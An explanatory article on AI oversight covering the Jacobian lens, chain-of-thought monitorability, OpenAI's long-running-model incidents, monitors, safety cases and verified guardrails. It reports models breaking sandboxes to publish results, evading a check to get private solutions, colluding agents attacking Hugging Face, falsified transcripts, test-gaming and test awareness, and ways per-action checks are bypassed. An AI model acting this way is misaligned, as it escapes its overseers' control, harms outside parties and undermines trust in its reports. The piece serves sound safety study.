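Both studies looked for something specific, a move or a rhyme. A newer method from Anthropic needs no such guess. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, ask which words an internal state makes the model more likely to say, now or later. They make a tiny change to the state h at one layer and calculate how it affects the final layer. Averaging this effect over many positions in 1,000 texts gives a matrix J for that layer. The readout is then

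lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(J h))

where W is the matrix the model normally uses to turn its final state into scores for words, norm rescales the numbers, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The result, which they call the *Jacobian lens*, is a ranked list of words. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted to five, for example, the list included "halfway" and "done", although neither word was in the prompt or the output.

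The lens is useful for oversight. It showed "secretly" and "trick" in a model that researchers had trained to write malicious code. It showed "fake" and "fictional" during some safety tests, a sign that the model had recognised it was being tested. Removing those representations sometimes brought out malicious behaviour that the test would otherwise have missed.

The words also matter to the model's reasoning. According to Anthropic, when researchers blocked the representations that the lens detects, Claude still conversed normally but lost its more complex reasoning abilities. However, most of the model's processing happens outside these representations. The basic lens covers only concepts that fit in a single token, and its readings in roughly the first third of the layers are mostly noise.

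None of these methods comes close to reading a plan that lasts hours. The longest forecast is 50 moves in Sokoban, where every part of the plan has a known place on a grid. The chess results cover a few moves, and the rhyme results cover one line of verse. The Jacobian lens works on a large general-purpose model, but an overseer can't learn from a readout like "secretly" which file the agent will change or when. Such a readout is more useful as a reason to look closely at a run.

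### Why long tasks lead models to write

An agent working for hours is unlikely to keep its whole plan in its activations. An ordinary language model runs through a fixed number of layers for each token, so it can do only a limited number of sequential reasoning steps before it must produce output. If it writes down an intermediate result, it can use that result as input and continue reasoning. Writing therefore gives it more computing time, as walking in circles does for the DRC. Long tasks usually require more of this writing because later decisions depend on many earlier results.

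*Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (Ward, Gould and Woodruff) uses the same kind of time horizon as METR to estimate how much models can do without writing out their reasoning. It reports that this horizon has doubled roughly every year, and that GPT-5.5 could answer questions that take people about three minutes, with a 50 percent success rate.

GPT-6 Astra can do much more. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts its horizon between eight minutes and an hour, and probably between 15 and 40 minutes. The estimate is rough because Astra scored at least 98 percent on ten of the 37 sets of tasks, which is too high to show the limit of its ability. But OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cites tests by the UK's AI Security Institute that also suggest a roughly tenfold increase.

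Half an hour is much less than a working day, so the hardest long tasks probably still require written reasoning. But a long job includes many shorter decisions, and Astra may be able to make quite difficult ones without writing anything about them.

### What makes the text less informative

In 2025, several OpenAI researchers co-wrote a paper that called chain-of-thought monitoring valuable but "fragile", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks*. Davies and Bearman (2026) list the conditions for it to work in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*. The model must need its chain of thought for complex reasoning, and the text must be readable and reflect the computation behind the answer. A monitor must also be able to catch harmful behaviour from the text, and do so better than from the actions alone.

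*Latent reasoning* could let a model reason without writing its steps out as text. Developers can build a model that repeats some of its layers before it produces a token, or that feeds its internal state back in without turning it into words. Davies and Bearman cite several such research models but say that no leading developer has confirmed using one in a frontier model. Press reports suggested that Astra repeats its layers in this way. OpenAI has not categorically confirmed this.

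The DRC also reasons in latent states, and researchers could still read its plans. This is mildly encouraging, but the DRC has only 1.29 million parameters, and its memory has the same layout as the board. A model that reasons in latent states about a company's accounts has no comparable layout to help researchers find its plans.

Training can also make the text less useful to a monitor. If developers penalise a model for writing that it intends to cheat, it may learn to cheat without writing down the intention, which makes the text look better than the behaviour. OpenAI says it is "fairly confident" that Astra's training put no significant direct pressure of this kind on its chain of thought.

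Compressed reasoning is easier to spot. Models can earn a reward for correct answers without writing readable prose, and they have drifted towards shorthand and odd uses of words. In one report on misaligned agents, OpenAI printed plain-language interpretations next to the agents' own reasoning. Davies and Bearman propose that developers publish a legibility score from 0 (unintelligible) to 4 (easy to follow), and Google DeepMind already reports legibility in line with this proposal.

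Even clear text may be *unfaithful*, meaning it doesn't reflect how the model reached its answer. The model may settle on an answer first and then write a plausible justification. Researchers can test for this by adding a hint to a question and checking whether the model mentions the hint when it affects the answer. They can also change the written reasoning to see whether the answer changes. Davies and Bearman recommend a set of such tests, since no single one detects every kind of unfaithfulness.

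### How developers measure monitorability

In OpenAI's tests, one model does a task and a second model, the monitor, answers a question about what the first one did. The monitor sees the chain of thought alone, the actions alone, or both. The question may be whether a planted hint influenced the first model's answer, which steps that model took to solve a problem, or whether it tried to cheat on a coding task.

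The score is the share of real cases the monitor catches multiplied by the share of innocent cases it clears. A monitor that catches 90 percent and clears 80 percent scores 0.72. A monitor that flags everything scores zero, because it clears none of the innocent cases.

Tests with hints need a correction, because the model might have reached the same answer without the hint. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026), which tests models that repeat their layers, uses this formula:

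score = (share of successes that the monitor attributes to the hint) ÷ R, with a maximum of 1

R is the share of successes that the hint caused. If a model succeeds 80 percent of the time with the hint and 40 percent without it, the hint caused half of its successes, so R is 0.5. A monitor that attributes 30 percent of the successes to the hint scores 0.3/0.5 = 0.6.

### The decline in GPT-6 Astra

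On 3 September 2026, OpenAI announced that Astra "shows a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models". Monitors that saw only the chain of thought did worse with Astra than with GPT-5.6 Sol for most text lengths. Monitors that saw everything also did worse overall, but those that saw only the actions did better, partly because Astra's final answers more often acknowledged what had influenced them.

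Most of the decline comes from Astra writing less. At the same effort setting, its chains of thought are much shorter than Sol's, and more of them are empty or nearly so. When OpenAI compared longer texts of equal length, the gap mostly closed. In two sets of tests, however, Astra remained harder to monitor even at equal length, giving what looked like independent reasons for answers that the test conditions had influenced. Requiring Astra to write more might therefore reverse some of the decline, but probably not all of it.

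OpenAI also measured how well models can control their chain of thought when a user asks them to, for example by writing it entirely in lowercase. For reasoning texts of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra complied in 60.9 percent of cases, compared with 16.1 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7 percent for GPT-5.5 Thinking. Complying is harmless in itself, but a monitor has less reason to trust reasoning text that a model can shape at will. This ability grew during Astra's reinforcement learning, and OpenAI is still investigating why.

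OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) stresses that the evidence that Astra could evade monitors comes largely from tests in which researchers told it to. OpenAI also defends the release by saying that Astra respects safety and security restrictions more often than Sol. But Astra often recognises that it is being tested, which weakens this defence. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found that Astra expressed this awareness in 50.6 percent of samples at the highest effort setting. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its own short evaluation were not substantial evidence either way.

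Other developers' results are mixed. Davies and Bearman report that Google DeepMind finds Gemini 4 Argon "more challenging" to monitor than its earlier models, though still legible. Google DeepMind also found that, after accounting for length, the model is no better than Gemini 3.1 Pro at controlling its chain of thought. Anthropic found Claude Mythos 5.1 slightly better at this than before. The companies use different tests, so readers can't tell from their figures whose models are easiest to monitor. Davies and Bearman want qualified outsiders to get the raw reasoning text and enough detail about each model's architecture to check whether the model really needs that text.

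OpenAI says it will not accept a further decline "beyond a limit" without new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to new situations. It is also studying monitors that read activations, which would bring oversight of language models closer to the Sokoban experiments. But a Sokoban level ends within 120 steps, so researchers could compare thousands of predicted routes with the routes the agent then took. For a job that takes hours, they would have far fewer completed runs to check, and they would first have to work out what a step of the plan looks like inside the model.

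## OpenAI's long-running model and the monitoring of whole runs

Around May 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known claim about how many pairs in a set of points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. OpenAI had built this general-purpose model to work alone for very long periods. Some employees were also using it for other work, where it did things that OpenAI's existing tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access, changed the model and its safeguards, and then restored limited use. Most of what outsiders know about this comes from OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published on 20 July 2026.

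### A model that kept trying

When earlier models ran into a restriction in their sandbox (an isolated computing environment), they stopped and went back to the user, but the new model often kept looking for a way around it.

In one incident, the model was working on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and found a real improvement. OpenAI had told it to post results only to Slack, the company's messaging service, but the model followed the contest's instructions, which were to submit results publicly. The sandbox should have prevented the submission, but after about an hour of trying, the model found a weakness in it and published its result. Earlier models had found no such weakness and gave up on that part of the task.

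OpenAI quickly withdrew the submission, but other contestants had already seen it. Several later record-breaking entries cited it, including one by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. OpenAI's model had published only a harmless technique for training small models, but if it had published a customer's data, OpenAI would have found that just as hard to take back.

Persistence makes a model more likely to get past a barrier. Suppose, for illustration, that each attempt has an independent 1 in 500 chance of working. A model that gives up after five attempts gets through about 1 percent of the time, while one that makes 500 attempts gets through about 63 percent of the time. A model that learns from its failures would do better. A sandbox's good record with models that give up early is therefore weak evidence that it will contain a persistent one.

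Developers can't simply train persistence away, because a model needs it to solve a hard mathematical problem. In this case the model was still trying to finish its task when it caused trouble, so it didn't need a secret long-term goal to do so. A later section covers whether training on week-long runs could produce such goals.

In another incident, the model noticed that other systems had already solved its assigned problem. Their solutions were private, but it tried to get them from the system that ran the evaluation. An automatic check blocked its first attempt, so it tried again using steps that the check did not detect. It wrote in its comments to the user and in its chain of thought that it was doing this to get round the check. Such openness makes this behaviour much easier to spot, but monitors can rely on it less with models whose reasoning is harder to monitor, such as GPT-6 Astra.

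### Why approving each action is not enough

Many safeguards for AI agents check one action at a time. They block forbidden actions and require the user's approval for sensitive ones. Over a long run, an agent can reach a forbidden result through actions that each pass these checks.

Suppose an office manager asks an agent to get prices for a staff lunch and tells it not to commit the company to anything.

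| Step | What the agent does | How the step looks by itself |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Asks a caterer the price of lunch for 40 people | A routine enquiry |
| 2 | Chooses a menu, since prices depend on the menu | Necessary for a quote |
| 3 | Gives the company's billing address | Normal on a quote form |
| 4 | Answers "yes" when the caterer offers to hold the date | Polite, and apparently free |

Under the caterer's terms, which the agent read at the start, a held date with a menu and a billing address counts as a booking. After step 4, the company owes a cancellation fee for a lunch the manager never ordered. She might have approved every step if the agent had shown them to her one by one.

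Stricter rules for single actions don't solve this. On another day, the manager might ask the agent to book the caterer, and the agent would send the same "yes". A rule based only on the current action must either approve both messages, which allows the forbidden booking, or block both, which prevents the legitimate one. To tell them apart, the rule must also use the user's instructions and the agent's earlier actions.

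The lunch agent could make this mistake without trying to evade anything. But an agent with information about what a check detects can choose steps that get past it, as OpenAI's model did. OpenAI therefore proposes that safeguards also address the question "what outcome is this sequence of actions working toward?"

### What OpenAI changed

The most important new safeguard was a monitor that reads the whole run as it develops and looks for signs that the model is bypassing a user's instruction or a safety boundary. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who can resume the work after a false alarm. OpenAI also made it easier for users to inspect long sessions, including the model's actions and the monitor's interventions.

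This gives a lot of responsibility to the user, who wants the job finished and may not be the person at risk. In the case of the private solutions, their owners had the most reason to object. When an action affects outsiders, it would be safer to send the alert to someone else as well.

OpenAI also found that its models got worse at remembering instructions during long runs. It trained the model to remember them, and reports that the model then stayed aligned for longer. This should help prevent an agent from forgetting, 2,000 actions later, that it must not commit the company to anything. It would do less to prevent the attempt to get the private solutions, in which the model worked around a restriction it had not forgotten.

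The company also turned its incidents into tests, to make the tests closer in length and content to real work. It reports that improvements on these tests led to safer behaviour in use, but gives no figures. Such tests are good at checking whether a known problem has returned, but much worse at finding a new one. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a further method, in which "auditor" agents keep altering a task to search for new kinds of misbehaviour. These agents found models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked progress, and inventing replacement records without telling the user.

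A recent OpenAI study found that models that often reason about the test itself respected warnings more often in real use than in the test, although a model that recognises a test might be expected to behave better in it. Models that scored better on the test still tended to behave better in real use, so the tests were useful for comparing models even though they did not give accurate rates of misbehaviour.

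### How good the evidence for the monitor is

OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of internal cases in which the model had misbehaved. It reports that the safeguards caught "considerably more" misaligned actions and that those they missed were all of low severity. OpenAI restored limited access based on these results.

The July account doesn't give the number of replays, the share of misaligned actions caught, or the number of false alarms. A small set of replays would leave the monitor's miss rate uncertain. Even if the monitor caught the problem in 20 out of 20 replays, its true miss rate could plausibly be as high as 14 percent. OpenAI notes that the replays were inexact, because the model makes random choices and engineers could not rebuild each environment perfectly, so the model didn't always attempt the same misaligned action. Since every case came from an incident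 OpenAI already knew about, the replays could not measure how well the monitor finds unfamiliar ones.

OpenAI itself judged how serious the misses were. It gives three examples:

- The model started a second coding agent with fewer restrictions than the job required.
- It explored other machines without a good reason, and tried unsuccessfully to get into some that belonged to other employees.
- It issued a command that would have stopped every program it had permission to stop on its machine. The command timed out before it ran.

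The first example seems minor. The other two are harder to dismiss, because the attempt in one could have succeeded and the command in the other could have run. Rating them by the damage they did makes sense for an incident log, but to judge a monitor, people need to know what could have happened after it failed to react. The third example could have destroyed other people's work.

False alarms matter too, especially on long runs. Suppose a monitor rereads the run after every action and raises a false alarm 0.1 percent of the time. If its errors are independent, a harmless run of 1,000 actions has a 63 percent chance of at least one needless pause. Users who see many of these pauses will get used to clicking "continue". OpenAI made the first version of its monitor cautious and has since tuned it to interrupt people less. It says this did not weaken the safeguards, but outsiders would need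 both the catch rate and the false-alarm rate to check that claim.

Using several monitors in sequence can reduce false alarms. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026) describes a system that starts with probes on the model's activations, similar to those researchers used to read plans in Sokoban. The later stages are a reviewing model, an investigating agent, a further automated investigation and finally people. Suppose one monitor catches 95 percent of bad runs and flags 5 percent of good ones. A second monitor then checks only the flagged runs, catching 95 percent of the bad ones and clearing 98 percent of the good ones. If their errors are independent, together they catch about 90 percent of bad runs and flag only 0.1 percent of good ones. Compared with the first monitor alone, this cuts false alarms fiftyfold but misses about twice as many bad runs.

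A monitor also needs to receive the agent's actions. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, found a weakness that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI told the two organisations that it had since fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they have not verified the fixes. Agents can also disable oversight by mistake. In a case OpenAI disclosed, a user had told an agent not to send Slack messages, and the agent misapplied the instruction to security alerts and switched them off.

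### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of their ability to exploit software flaws. The agents ran on several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and what OpenAI calls a "highly-persistent internal model". They were supposed to work separately, but *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 of them communicated on a shared message board, where they posted over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

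Most of the agents that started using the board had tasks that were impossible because of unintended faults in the benchmark. They looked for ways to fool the automatic scorer instead of giving up and reporting failure. The attack seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked, and agents joined it even though they recognised that it was outside the scope of their tasks.

The incident exposes a limit of monitoring each run separately. One agent on the board assigned work to hundreds of others, and some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group. A run that looks fairly harmless can be part of a harmful group project, just as a harmless-looking action can be part of a harmful run. A monitor needs to compare runs to detect such a project.

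The records were not entirely reliable either. Some agents looked for ways to alter their own transcripts, and about 7 percent of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated contained false entries, all small in scale. The investigators also had around 1,300 very long transcripts to review, so they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as "often-unreliable". People responding to an attack in progress would have had much less time.

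The investigation had limits. Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They did not examine earlier incidents during training, OpenAI's own investigation or its planned fixes. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but they state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where noted. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. They also acknowledge that concern about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future affected some of their editing decisions.

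OpenAI published its account of the long-running model a week after the attack, and reported no serious circumvention of safeguards since it had restored access several weeks earlier. This is compatible with the attack, because the statement was about employees' use of the model under the new monitor, while the attack came from a benchmark test. But the new safeguards did not protect Hugging Face, and people who read only the July account would have thought OpenAI was controlling its most persistent agents better than it was.

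### Two pauses and a model held back

In August, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, while it strengthened its research systems and expanded monitoring. It kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* gives two reasons: the attack on Hugging Face and early evidence that Astra might have reached OpenAI's "Critical" level of cyber capability.

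In September, a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access, and OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models again. The company says a monitor caught the incident, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room*. This is better evidence for its monitoring than any replay, because the incident was new and happened in a real training run, but one success doesn't show how often the monitor catches such incidents.

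During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents attack its defences. The agents found ways to escape their sandboxes, communicate with agents they were meant to be isolated from, and reach the internet. Training resumed on 1 October, after 11 days, without live internet access. In a statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the company said it had found no route to the internet that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors. Routes that are harder to exploit may still exist, and an agent that keeps trying for an hour or a week may find one. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

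OpenAI also held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), an overview from November, the company explains that it needed more time to meet its safety standards. By then, OpenAI was monitoring every internal use of its frontier models that involved tools.

The company also built Control Room, a faster way to stop its research models. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains that the system checks whether a research job still has permission to run each time the job requests output from a model. If a monitor orders a stop, the model stops producing output for that job within 35 seconds. If Control Room fails, it refuses every request. The 35 seconds start at the decision to intervene, so they don't include the time it takes to notice a problem. An agent that acts once a second could take another 35 actions before it stops, so irreversible actions still need approval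 in advance. OpenAI is trying to reduce the delay to zero.

### Safety cases for training runs

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the idea to safety-critical industries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that AI developers use them to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop as well as to release. Covering development matters for long-running agents because the attack on Hugging Face happened during testing, so a review just before release would have come too late to prevent it.

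On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this would amount to a safety case, though OpenAI called that an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power would be hard.

OpenAI's guidelines cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, they ask developers to avoid rewarding models for gaming their tasks and to store transcripts where agents cannot alter them. Developers should also have live monitoring that catches most misaligned actions, alerts a person on call and automatically pauses the run. The guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, not to the use of finished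 models inside or outside the company, so they would not have covered the employees' use of the long-running model.

Developers might claim in a safety case that a monitor will stop an agent before it does serious damage. They would have to show that the monitor receives every action, misses few dangerous ones, and can stop the run quickly enough. If an agent attempts something seriously harmful in one run out of 1,000 and the monitor misses 10 percent of these attempts, it will miss about ten in 100,000 runs. This estimate will be too low if agents tend to misbehave in the ways the monitor is worst at detecting.

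Raj reports that by November, OpenAI required an approved safety case for every research job in which a model acts as an agent. Only six weeks earlier, the company had described full safety cases as a distant goal, so approval probably provides less assurance than it would for an aircraft. Outsiders need to see the arguments and evidence to judge how much less.

### What critics want, and how OpenAI replies

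Researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) argue that better security alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. METR wants independent investigations into why models misbehave. The Decoder reports that investigators would need to run the models themselves, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents. Ideally, they would also retrain models without parts of that data to see whether the behaviour changes. Such an investigation would be much broader than Wijk and colleagues' six-day review.

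In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's systems. On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, objected that the evaluators' work was very narrow in scope, that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. She told Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that employees help outsiders find their blind spots. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz praised OpenAI for its choice of assessors and for inviting them voluntarily, but concluded that the agreements fell short of Altman's promise.

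OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time. Assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work on outside assurance, said the assessors were getting deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

Apollo's project will examine some of the claims that a safety case for long-running agents would depend on. For four months, a team of six will investigate whether training rewarded models for covertly working against their developers, whether models have tried to do so inside OpenAI, and whether the models' reasoning would reveal it. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but it can't ask for a finding to be removed just because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell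 it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently.

OpenAI also argues that caution is a disadvantage when competitors may not be as careful. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, cited the company's training pause as an example when they proposed common safety standards for all developers. Developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before their models passed agreed levels of capability, and the requirements for the first level would focus on whether people can monitor the models. The proposal does not settle who would enforce the limits. OpenAI suggests measuring capability partly by how well a model predicts text, but its published scores are based on internal code, which outsiders cannot check.

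## Using a world model to check an AI system's actions

OpenAI's monitors check what an agent has already written or done, so they may detect a harmful step too late. People could instead use a world model to predict the effects of each proposed action and block any that are too risky. This world model would be separate from the agent, and people would build or inspect it for this purpose. Some researchers hope to prove that approved actions are safe, while others would settle for a careful estimate of the risk.

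### A battery, a model and a proof

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes systems with a quantitative safety guarantee that depends on three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or proves an upper limit on the chance that it doesn't. The AI system itself can remain a black box.

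They argue that testing can't provide such a guarantee because testers may miss a serious fault. They point out that evaluators examined ChatGPT for months, yet users got round its safety restrictions within a day of its release.

Suppose a neural network controls a battery that serves a few hundred homes. Every 15 minutes it proposes a rate of charging or discharging, and it tries to buy electricity when it is cheap and sell when it is expensive. Ignoring losses, the world model needs two equations, in which power is negative when the battery discharges:

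stored energy afterwards = stored energy before + power × ¼ hour

load on the transformer = demand from the homes + power

Nobody can predict exactly when people will boil a kettle, so the model gives a range for demand, which is 380 to 440 kW during the day and can reach 540 kW between 6 and 7 pm. The specification requires the stored energy to stay between 20 and 90 kWh and the load at or below 500 kW. The verifier checks each proposal against the whole range of demand.

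| Time | Stored energy | Proposal | Stored energy afterwards | Highest possible load | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 pm | 65 kWh | Charge at 80 kW | 85 kWh | 520 kW | Refuse |
| 3 pm | 65 kWh | Charge at 60 kW | 80 kWh | 500 kW | Allow |
| 5.45 pm | 65 kWh | Discharge at 40 kW | 55 kWh | 400 kW | Refuse |

At the middle of the demand range, the first proposal would produce a load of only 490 kW, so a check based on averages would approve it. *Safe Bottom-Up Flexibility Provision from Distributed Energy Resources* (2025) criticises some earlier learning methods for energy systems for keeping within limits only on average, which doesn't guarantee keeping within them at all times.

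The third proposal breaks neither limit in the next 15 minutes. But during the evening peak, the battery must supply 40 kW to keep the load down to 500 kW, which uses 10 kWh every 15 minutes. Starting from 55 kWh, its charge would fall below the 20 kWh minimum before 7 pm. Like the agent that accidentally booked a lunch, the controller can reach a forbidden result through steps that each look acceptable.

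The verifier can prevent this without simulating every possible evening. It needs a *certificate*, a condition that is easy to check and that guarantees safety as long as it holds. For this battery, the certificate could be:

stored energy ≥ 20 + 10 × (quarter-hours of peak demand still to come)

At 6 pm this requires 60 kWh. If the battery then discharges at 40 kW, its stored energy and the required amount both fall by 10 kWh every 15 minutes, so the condition still holds at 7 pm. The verifier therefore only has to reject any proposal that would violate the certificate or one of the other limits.

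### How much a proof about a model is worth

Dalrymple and colleagues rank possible versions of each part by how much safety they would provide. A learned black-box simulator, which is effectively what Dreamer 4's world model is, ranks just above having no model. Models that experts have fully audited rank higher, and models proved consistent with the laws of physics rank higher still.

"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" ranks verifiers on a scale from 0 to 10 and counts only the top three levels as strong enough. A verifier at level 8 can measure how much of the space of possible situations it has not yet covered. At level 9 it proves an upper limit on the chance of failure, and at level 10 the proof is also short enough for people to read and check. Standard test suites and automated red-teaming rank between 2 and 5.

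Even a perfect proof can fail if the world model is wrong. If the chance of a model error is at most ε at each step, a guarantee over n steps holds in reality with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in 10,000, the battery's guarantee holds for a day of 96 steps with a probability of at least 99 percent. For a year, that lower bound drops to 3 percent. A model error won't always overload the transformer, but the proof no longer rules out an overload.

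For this reason, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest approving a system for a limited period and checking it again before it continues. They also want a monitor to check for signs that the model is wrong, such as an afternoon demand of 450 kW, and to hand over to a simpler backup controller if it finds any. The backup has to suit the situation. Switching the battery off at 6.30 pm could cause the overload that the specification forbids, so the backup would have to keep discharging it.

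### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks and a co-author of the guaranteed safe AI paper, has proposed a system that could judge actions nobody has described in equations. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes this system, called *Scientist AI*, which has two parts. The first is a world model that generates theories to explain the available data, and the second answers questions by estimating probabilities from those theories. Developers would train the system to explain the world, not to pursue goals in it or to please people.

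A Scientist AI could help researchers choose experiments, but its main use for oversight is as a guardrail. When another AI system proposes an action, the Scientist AI estimates the chance that the action will cause harm, and the guardrail blocks it if that chance is above a limit that people have set.

Bengio and colleagues expect such a system to become more accurate and safer with more computing power. Its training objective has a single best solution, the correct probabilities, and more computation should bring the system closer to that solution. This argument is based on the system's design, and practical training might still fall well short of that solution.

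### The cost of listening to the worst credible theory

Suppose the battery's controller wants to charge at 60 kW on a very hot day. According to one theory, the transformer is in good condition and the chance of damage is 0.001. According to another, its insulation is worn and the chance is 0.2. The evidence so far gives the first theory a weight of 0.9 and the second a weight of 0.1. The average risk is

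0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.0209

If the risk limit is 0.05, a guardrail that uses the average risk allows the action. A more cautious guardrail uses the highest risk given by any credible theory, which is 0.2, and blocks it.

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) rank theories from highest to lowest weight. They count a theory as credible if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of that theory and all those ranked above it. The worn-insulation theory has 0.1 of the total weight, so it counts as credible whenever α is 0.1 or less.

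This caution makes it possible to prove a guarantee, provided the true theory was on the list from the start. If α is smaller than δ times the true theory's starting weight, there is a probability of at least 1 − δ that the true theory always stays among the credible ones, so the highest credible risk is never below the true risk.

The cost becomes clear if the guardrail refuses 1,000 actions like this one, each on a separate but similar transformer:

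| True condition of the transformers | Weight | Expected cases of damage prevented | Harmless actions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.9 | 1 | 999 |
| Worn | 0.1 | 200 | 800 |

If the weights are right, there is a 90 percent chance that the guardrail blocks 999 harmless actions to prevent one case of damage. That may be sensible if the damage could kill someone, but not if someone would only have to reset a fuse. Also, when the guardrail blocks an action, nobody learns what it would have done, so the mistaken theory can keep its weight. Bengio and colleagues suggest limiting this overcaution by having a mentor show the agent safe behaviour.

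The check has to be more cautious when there are many theories. With 1,024 equally likely theories and a 95 percent guarantee, α must be below about 0.00005, so a theory with one twenty-thousandth of the total weight can block an action.

Bengio and colleagues ran an experiment in which an agent chose among ten levers on a simulated slot machine for up to 25 turns. The machine exploded if a payout exceeded a set limit, so the most profitable levers were also the most dangerous. Over 10,000 runs, the most cautious guardrails allowed few explosions, but they refused almost every action, so the agent earned little. Guardrails with an intermediate level of caution, set by the parameter α, performed much like one that used the average risk, sometimes with more explosions and less reward.

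The researchers also gave one guardrail the true probability of an explosion. Even this guardrail allowed many explosions when its limit was 0.1 per action, because an agent that takes a 10 percent risk 25 times has a 93 percent chance of at least one explosion. The limit on each action therefore needs to depend on how many actions the agent will take.

Caution also helps when an agent might tamper with the evidence. One theory might define harm as the sensor reporting damage, and another as damage to the transformer itself. Both predict the same data until someone disconnects the sensor. A sufficiently cautious guardrail keeps both theories, so it can block the first attempt to disconnect the sensor if that would be harmful under the second.

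### What researchers have built

The largest attempt to put these ideas into practice is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at the UK government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). David Dalrymple, a lead author of the guaranteed safe AI paper, launched it. The original plan was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and so persuade other countries to release powerful AI only through a verified "gatekeeper". *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (University of Oxford, 2025) reports that nine teams were to develop such guarantees for safety-critical uses.

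The programme has since dropped its plan to develop specialised AI models and moved £18 million from that work into tools that help AI agents write and check proofs. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (November 2025) that ordinary frontier models were likely to gain the necessary skills soon. Nora Ammann has replaced Dalrymple as director, and he is now a technical adviser. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, Ammann adds that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely.

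ARIA also cancelled a second round of projects on physical systems and is spending £22 million on eight cybersecurity projects instead, according to its *Safeguarded AI* page. The first-round projects are continuing. One of them, described in PSAL Oxford's *ARIA SAGEflex*, covers batteries, electric cars and heat pumps on the British grid. It has produced a method for coordinating large numbers of these devices within the network's limits, but the project's page gives no measured safety guarantee. Elsewhere, *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (2026) combines a learned grid controller, which makes the high-level decisions, with a shield that enforces safety locally.

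The move to cybersecurity makes sense, because a program's behaviour is much easier to specify than a city's. Ammann cites HACMS, an earlier American military programme in which formally verified software withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a crewed helicopter. This is good evidence for proofs about software, but much weaker evidence for proofs that a neural network will act safely around people.

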